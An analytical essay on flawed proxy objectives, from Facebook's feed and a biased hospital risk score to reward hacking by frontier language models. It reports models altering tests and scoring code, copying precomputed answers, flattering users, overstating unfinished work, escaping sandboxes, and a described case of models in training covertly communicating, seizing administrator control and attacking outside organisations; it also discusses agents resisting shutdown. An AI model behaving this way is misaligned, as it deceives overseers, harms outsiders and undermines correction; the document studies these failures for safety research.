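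Milli and colleagues also tested an obvious remedy, ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the opposing side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So ranking by what users say they want can make a feed more one-sided, at least with so few tweets to choose from. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

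Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election are the main evidence against large effects from ranking. Guess and colleagues (2023), as reported by Milli and colleagues, found that the platforms' ranking had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more people dislike the opposing political side than their own. They measured this between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A companion study found that reshares amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs. This counts against the strongest reading of Facebook's memos, which blamed reshares for much of the trouble.

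These findings conflict less than they seem to. Milli's participants rated their feelings after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes weeks later, and irritation at a tweet may fade by then. The null results are strong evidence against the claim that a few months of engagement ranking makes individual readers much more polarised. But they cannot rule out that ranking affects readers by changing what people post. A person who switches to a different feed still reads posts that the Polish party wrote to suit everyone else's ranking. To detect that effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole countries or communities and compare them. For now, the evidence supports a small immediate harm to each reader, and the harm to society remains uncertain.

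### A hospital score that only makes predictions

A system can also do large-scale harm without choosing any actions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that identifies patients who might benefit from extra care. The program uses a year of insurance records, excluding race, to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year. It automatically selects patients in the top 3 percent for the extra care and prompts doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

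The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure. Less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, about $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this spending gap to obstacles such as poverty and to how the health system treats Black patients.

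To isolate the effect of the measure, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same records and changed only the label, the quantity the model learns to predict. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
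| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Cost was a somewhat useful proxy, since 3 percent of patients chosen at random would have had only about 3 percent of the chronic conditions. It might also have passed a simple check of racial representation, because Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the whole sample and 14.1 percent of the group chosen by predicted cost. Finding the fault requires comparing how ill the patients are.

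Standard tests would probably have missed it. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used programs of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure. The testing that Reviewer 4 relied on would miss the problem too if it used the same proxy as the training.

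Human oversight did not correct much either. Of the patients who entered the care programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer eased this concern by repeating the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationally. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This result came from past records, and the partners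 still had to put the new label into use. But the new label required no new type of model and no change to the other data.

### How much of the harm was overoptimisation?

The problem in the hospital case was almost entirely the choice of the wrong measure. A perfect predictor of cost would have had the same bias. The program did not search for actions that would raise its score, and nothing in the study suggests that predicting cost helped patients up to a point and then hurt them. Incentives played some part, because such programmes are partly meant to save money and cost data are readily available. Still, the manufacturer cooperated once it saw the results.

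Facebook's case is more mixed. Its measure was wrong from the start because it gave a quarrel the same credit as a conversation and treated anger as approval. Overoptimisation probably made the problem worse as publishers and parties learned what the ranking rewarded. However, the evidence for this comes from the parties' accounts and the memos. No published data show the quality of the feed rising and then falling as optimisation pressure increased.

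Much of that pressure came from people. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that social media companies largely use static models trained on users' histories, not reinforcement learning (RL). They suggest that a company's repeated use of such models can be seen as "human-driven RL". At Facebook, the model predicted reactions, engineers changed the weights and watched the effect on daily users, and people who wrote posts rewrote them. Together, the model, the engineers and these users optimised the proxy fairly hard without a general agent.

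The company's incentives are a separate matter. If Facebook's managers mainly wanted engagement, the feed was giving its designers what they wanted, and other people were harmed. Russell compared this to what economists call externalities, damage that falls outside the objective of whoever causes it. He also noted that governments can measure and tax pollution, but manipulating people's preferences is very hard to put a price on.

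The two disputed corrections help to separate these causes. Removing the weight on "angry" did not reduce user activity on Facebook, so a desire for engagement can't fully explain why the change came more than a year after it was first proposed. One staff member explained that "the voice of caution won out" against treating emotions differently. Better and earlier evidence might have brought that change forward. With downstream MSI, the company already had encouraging test results for civic and health posts, but Zuckerberg would still accept a wider change only if it didn't reduce engagement much. A better way of finding faults in the objective would not have removed that condition.

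## Do today's general-purpose models exploit the measures they are trained and tested on?

Facebook's engineers tuned one measure for one ranking task, whereas developers combine many measures for general-purpose models that may write software, answer medical questions or plan holidays. Evaluators have found that most of the general models they tested exploit such measures at least occasionally, with rates ranging from under 1 percent to over 60 percent.

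### How developers set a general model's objectives

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it again to behave usefully. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on good responses written by people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each response with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour, and OpenAI says it is difficult to define the right set of signals.

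Some signals come from reward models. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points for A means about 88 percent. These scores reflect what people preferred but not why. If raters tend to favour confident, neatly formatted answers, training can raise the score by making every answer confident and neat, as Wang and colleagues point out. Developers also use AI models as judges in place of people, which makes it easier to score large numbers of answers but brings in the judge's own biases.

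*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI risk, describes how several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models OpenAI trained with it mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those outputs.

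In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically by comparing the final result with a known one or by running unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected output. Tone doesn't affect the score, but neither does how the model reached the result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a sound derivation.

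Developers also write principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages flattery. OpenAI considers agreement with the Model Spec when it designs reward signals, so a principle written in ordinary English reaches the model partly as a score. Users then add their own objectives through instructions. Nobody converts these instructions into rewards, and how the model responds to them depends on what earlier training reinforced.

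A model like this fits neither side of Reviewer 4's distinction. It can do tasks that nobody designed it for, but it learned many of its habits on narrow tasks, each with its own score. Any of those scores can have a flaw like the one in CoastRunners. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

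### o3 and the scoring code

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. On HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. It typically altered the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer and returned it instead of working one out.

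In RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around. Those tasks may also have been harder, so METR could not tell which difference mattered. METR looked for cheating by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model flag transcripts. On a set of older runs, each method missed cases that the other found, so the true rates of cheating may be considerably higher.

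Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no information about what a race was, o3 could describe what users wanted. After one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also added instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
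|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The gap between 70 and 80 percent is only two runs, so none of these instructions clearly helped. This weakens the case that general models solve the problem of objectives because people can tell them what to do. The instruction was clear and the model could explain it, but a habit from training apparently outweighed it. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its score on these tests, which probably resembled the tasks OpenAI had trained it on.

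o3 may have treated the tests as puzzles in which any trick was allowed. METR takes this possibility seriously, and on some tasks o3 reliably answered that its exploits matched what users wanted. This explanation is less convincing when the prompt forbade cheating. METR knows of only one case in which a human participant exploited the tasks this way, even though participants could earn money for high scores. However, they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

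### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

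If OpenAI is right, the fault was in how the reward signals were weighted, as it was in several of the proxies that Pan and colleagues built. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

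OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. That comparison relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that supplied the new reward signal, so it was likely to favour a model trained to please. The standard comparison for the hospital program in Obermeyer's study had the same weakness, since it judged the program by how well it predicted cost.

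Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

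This is probably the clearest case of a flawed reward affecting a mass-market general model. The task was ordinary conversation, and the model had learned to produce answers that people rewarded. There was no test code to tamper with and no sign of a plan to deceive anyone.

### Sibling models with different training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on realistic multi-step jobs such as searching computer logs, processing data and speeding up a program. Each job could be done honestly or through shortcuts like those an agent might find in an ordinary testing system. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers near the input data and copied them. The instructions described the job but did not mention cheating or monitoring. A separate program recalculated the right answer and checked the agent's logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest.

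Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1-Zero, can be compared unusually closely because they share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5).

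Reinforcement learning is the most obvious explanation for the difference between the two models, but their later training also differed in other ways, and Thaman does not treat the comparison as proof. The table also includes five other models and results on harder versions of the jobs, which had more data, tighter limits and misleading files but the same available shortcuts.

| Model | Jobs completed correctly | Exploit rate, standard jobs | Exploit rate, harder jobs |
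|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Small differences between the low rates mean little, because testing was expensive and the samples were therefore modest. But all 13 models cheated more on the harder jobs. Honest solutions to those jobs took a median of 23 steps when they succeeded, compared with 12 for the standard jobs, so the shortcut saved more work. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 only on the standard jobs would have concluded that it never cheats.

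Thaman also linked jobs into chains, where each job needed the previous one's output. Exploits were rare in short chains and rose sharply once a chain reached five jobs. The fifth job was the first that the grader scored on hidden data, so the agent could no longer check its own result. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they cannot tell whether honest work has succeeded. The rise at five jobs fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of being unable to check results from the effect of chain length.

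Better test design prevented most of the exploits. Thaman protected the files used for grading, restricted what the agent could read, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). The original setup followed common practice in public tests of coding agents, so it was not artificially weak. A good deal of reward hacking by general models therefore depends on careless scoring that competent engineers can fix. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models get better at finding subtler exploits, and treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

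### The rates in late 2026

Thaman's models are now old. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker of AI hazards, including reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often several models cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with reward hacking |
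|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan has ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan paid for the public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The two worst models in the table were made by Google and xAI, both customers, so commercial ties alone would not explain the ranking.

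An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, about the same as Fable 5.2. That pattern would be much easier to fix than a small tendency to cheat in all of them.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter when an agent is used heavily. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent with 50 chances a day would cheat about twice a day at Fable 5.2's rate.

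Some leading models had much worse results in mid-2026. Rogero cites METR's June finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same set of software tasks. Cursor's developer had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as the result of finding a known answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers a study of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had not prompted any model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope.

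### Why are some of the strongest models among the lowest?

How often a model cheats seems to depend more on its training than on its capability. Astra and Fable 5.2 would have some of the highest rates in Gray Swan's results if cheating simply rose with capability, but they don't. In Thaman's tests, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of jobs, but only o3 cheated on the standard ones. Rogero's review describes two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. Because the exceptions in each study came from a single developer, that developer's training is a natural explanation.

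Like Yao's larger models, strong models may also have less need to cheat because they can do more tasks honestly. Thaman's results on harder tasks support this. Gray Swan's scenarios may be easy for Astra, in which case harder ones would raise its rate of cheating.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic found a large drop in a test that models mostly could not pass honestly. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that it had deliberately weakened. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5, from June, used files or credentials from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for September's Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for November's Mythos 5.2.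 The models became more capable over those five months, so they must also have become more likely to stop when they could not finish the task legitimately, at least in this test.

But they may have behaved well partly because the test was recognisable. Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

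OpenAI's results raise a similar doubt. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 0.0 percent on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied, "I do not find it encouraging" to see specific bad behaviours fall from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to almost zero. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that less than two months separated the two models. In that time, OpenAI would have had to correct serious failures, probably with new methods.

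A sudden drop to zero could mean that OpenAI found a general solution, or that it trained away only the behaviours its tests covered. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, six days after publication to explain how the tests related to training. The revised card also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

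Finally, some cheating may have become harder to see. METR warned in 2025 that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it also rewards exploits that the monitor misses. The fall in blatant cheating is probably real for the leading models, since Gray Swan found low rates with its own scenarios. The tests provide much less evidence about work where good results are hard to tell from bad ones.

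### Work that is hard to check

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026) is a user's account, based mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or loosely specified tasks, the models often left out difficult parts, stopped early and presented the work as complete. In a small project that involved reproducing a published paper, for example, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its report.

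When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer too. In Greenblatt's experience, runs that cheated and overstated their results could look better while achieving less.

Greenblatt suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked finished. This is plausible because a reward model that can't verify a result can only score its appearance. Greenblatt does not think the models were pursuing a hidden plan or sabotaging anything.

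This is one expert's impression, not a measurement. Greenblatt pushed the models close to their limits, often with little supervision, and said people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming probably see less of the problem. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that it would be greatly reduced on similar tasks within a year, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about the quality of the work.

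Some evidence from ordinary use supports the impression. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that models often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce judged nearly 2 percent of the sessions to be flagrant or highly consequential cases.

Some of the improvement that Greenblatt predicted has also occurred. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that in a test from Anthropic's June safety report on Claude Fable 5, the model summarised code dishonestly in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But a test can label a summary dishonest only when the right answer is known, so it covers the easier part of the problem.

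### What have developers changed?

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems even when user metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to the impressions of people who test models by hand. Changing the training signal itself has proved harder than changing how OpenAI evaluates its models.

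Developers can repair a flawed check, as Thaman did, or penalise the model for exploiting it. METR prefers repairing the check because penalties may teach a model to hide its exploits. But when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that agents were using to find answers, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

Another method, called inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the reward. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the check is acceptable. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, so training does not reinforce disobedience. Anthropic found that learning to reward hack can make other bad conduct more common, and inoculation prompting reduced that effect. Rogero notes that researchers have found gaps in the method and do not understand well why it works.

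According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a 2026 commentary, Anthropic took the more drastic step of pausing its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning to do from their training data.

### How much harm has it done?

METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign" because the exploits were easy to notice and the models described them openly. The incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* are more varied, but no agent took effective steps to disable its monitors or erase the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if developers had applied it. It also judges that the agents were far from able to keep a rogue copy of themselves running against a determined effort to shut it down.

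The most serious known case, which Rogero describes, came in July 2026. For over two months, OpenAI models in training had exploited an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed. It removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked several outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

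These attacks show that an agent pursuing a test score can do real damage to outsiders. They fell far short of a catastrophe as Marklund and colleagues defined it in November, which requires losing a large part of what people value. But the damage depended on what the models could reach and break into, as well as on how often they cheated. UK AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm and be harder to catch, even if they cheat at the same rate.

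## Does testing and revising an objective catch its faults in time?

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had already got around one attempt to correct them. Reviewer 4 might call this ordinary engineering, since OpenAI found the problem and no catastrophe followed. A critic might answer that OpenAI found it only because a system crashed. Years before such agents existed, researchers were arguing about whether engineers can correct an objective in time.

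### A robot that fetches coffee

LeCun and Russell disagreed about Facebook in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, but their argument was mostly about a robot. In Russell's simple model, the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best policy is to press the button, however unlikely the person is to intervene. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of intervention is 1 percent, leaving the person alone yields 0.99 points on average and pressing the button yields 1. The robot needs no survival instinct or wish to dominate. Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as staying switched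 on.

LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent to have no way of adding terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will cause deaths, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes. LeCun is right within Russell's model, because a 2-point penalty for pressing the button outweighs any gain from pressing it, which can never exceed 1 point.

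Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had written an article with LeCun on the subject, argued that attacking people would be a risky way to protect a coffee delivery. A robot powerful enough to ignore that risk would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The penalty for pressing the button doesn't cover the force field, which again earns the robot 1 point instead of 0.99. A designer could add another penalty, but only after thinking of force fields. Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many such caveats to add each one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

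Engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, unlike a person's or a company's. Besides safeguard terms, LeCun proposed making part of the objective trainable so that people could teach the machine to behave. Reward models now do something like this, although the flattering version of GPT-4o showed that rewards learned from people can have faults too. As a last resort, LeCun suggested building a second machine solely to stop the first. He argued that the second would win "because specialized machines always beat general ones". That is true in chess but doubtful in computer security, where developers now use general models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 to look for flaws.

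Russell objected to fixed objectives in general. Standard textbooks assume that a machine's objective is fixed and known, but he saw no hope of working out the right one in advance and installing it. He preferred machines that are uncertain about what people want and leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear. Neither Russell nor LeCun expected designers to get the objective right the first time, but LeCun trusted people to correct the machine from outside, whereas Russell wanted a machine designed from the start to allow for its objective being wrong.

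The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarising the argument, thought it came down to whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining existential risk. A one in 1,000 chance of failure is excellent if the worst outcome is a bad batch of coffee, but when all eight billion people could die, it amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives. LeCun, however, never adopted Bengio's figure. He held that a machine would threaten humanity's existence only if someone explicitly designed it to, so the disagreement was also about how large the risk was.

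### Do bad objectives fail early?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, explain in more detail why faults should be discovered before they can do much damage. They imagine someone asking a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal, and people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. On this view, a machine without common sense would never get the chance to turn the world's resources into paperclips, as one does in a well-known thought experiment.

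Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the self-driving car. Cars improved through repeated rounds of driving, collecting data and driving in harder conditions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved through a similar cycle in a few hours by playing against itself, but cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. Companies that took more risks did worse. Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause success. They compare only four companies, but their explanation is credible because people can easily blame a crash on the car.

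They treat social media as an exception. It is very hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm, so a bad feed does not do the same immediate damage to a company's reputation. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose safeguards that don't depend on getting the objective right. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. These measures limit what a system can affect, however capable it becomes. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes that such control is enough without alignment, which means making the system's own aims match what people want.

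General agents have partly followed the path that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. ChatGPT's dots, for example, ask the user to confirm each payment. But developers have kept offering models that evaluators had caught cheating in tests, because the models were useful anyway. People would respond differently to a shoplifting robot. A failure in low-stakes use leads to a redesign only if it bothers the developer or the customers enough.

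Their argument also assumes that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. A system might behave well only until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an important engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

Their position has since developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want alignment to be only one of many kinds of defence, and society's resilience to become central. They also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

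The reviewers' verdict supports the case for testing, since people who looked closely could see that the work was bad. The growing gap is harder to reconcile with the 2025 argument. If an agent earns trust on tasks that people can check and then receives tasks that they can't, its earlier success is weak evidence of how it will handle the later ones.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, is similarly optimistic. Drawing on decades of environmental alarms, it argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and that workable remedies are closer at hand. Its writers claim no special knowledge of AI, so their argument is mainly a reason to ask for a detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen, which Russell's coffee robot is too simple to provide.

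### Can a useful system have the wrong goal?

In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel gave another reason for confidence. In classic arguments about AI risk, engineers often build a very capable machine and then give it a goal. Garfinkel argued that engineers develop goals and abilities together, so a system with a bad goal is also useless. A kitchen robot rewarded only for clear worktops, for example, would throw away the dinner, and its makers could hardly call it good at tidying until they had improved the objective. On this view, engineers can't make much progress on capability without also improving objectives.

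*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* offers some support, arguing that many mistakes that look like stupidity come from a wrong goal. In its example, every soldier in a military drone's training data wore a hat and the civilians did not. The drone learned to shoot people in hats and shot a child wearing one. The army would want to fix this whether it called the fault incompetence or misalignment.

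But the drone example also shows how the argument can fail. If the army tested the drone on pictures from the same source as the training data, it would pass every test, and it would seem useful and seem to have the right goal until it encountered the child. A wrong goal makes a system useless only in cases where the right goal would lead to different behaviour, and the tests may not include those cases.

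Garfinkel's argument also applies less directly to language models, because they acquire most of their abilities before developers train them towards a more specific objective. Developers still have to make such a model useful enough to sell, but a useful model can still have a faulty aim. For example, o3 could write good software and also plan to cheat on a test of it.

Developers could try to close the gap by withholding the reward until they are sure of the result. Suppose a company gives a trading agent some capital and rewards it only if the profit is still there a year later and an audit finds nothing wrong. That would remove much of the reward for work that merely looks good. But the agent would still be learning to satisfy an audit, and a skilled enough agent might learn to mislead the auditors.

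### Agents that learn from experience

The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or energy use, and the user's goal would determine which measurements count. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to adjust the reward.

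In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that this plan would fail. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. A much more powerful agent could force the user to exercise constantly and prevent anyone from turning the agent off.

The user would notice the paint shaker, and Byrnes accepts that developers can fix faults like that. Byrnes calls the process of revision "the usual agent debugging loop" and considers it a great approach for now and for a while yet. The loop stops working when an agent plans well enough to treat the programmers' intervention as another obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects correction might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

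Byrnes also notes that in many reinforcement learning systems, the agent chooses between plans using a learned estimate of how much reward each will bring. It corrects the estimate only after it has carried out a plan and received the actual reward. This works well if the mistake was a wrong turn in a maze, but the correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself to an outside computer or rewrite its own reward function.

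One reply is that the usual testing and revising will probably fix near-term faults, which Byrnes does not dispute. A bolder reply, close to Garfinkel's, is that faulty rewards will limit how capable agents become. On this view, an agent that learns to write research papers that only look right will not become a great researcher, so developers will have to solve the problem of objectives before they can build anything very dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. This argument seems plausible for work that nobody can judge, but less convincing where people can eventually tell whether a result is good without understanding how the agent achieved it, as with a profitable company or a working app.

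Byrnes does not apply the full argument to current language models. These models inherit much of their behaviour from human writing, so Byrnes thinks that if a model seems nice, that is some evidence that it is. But Byrnes saw a small, growing amount of callous behaviour as developers added more reinforcement learning.

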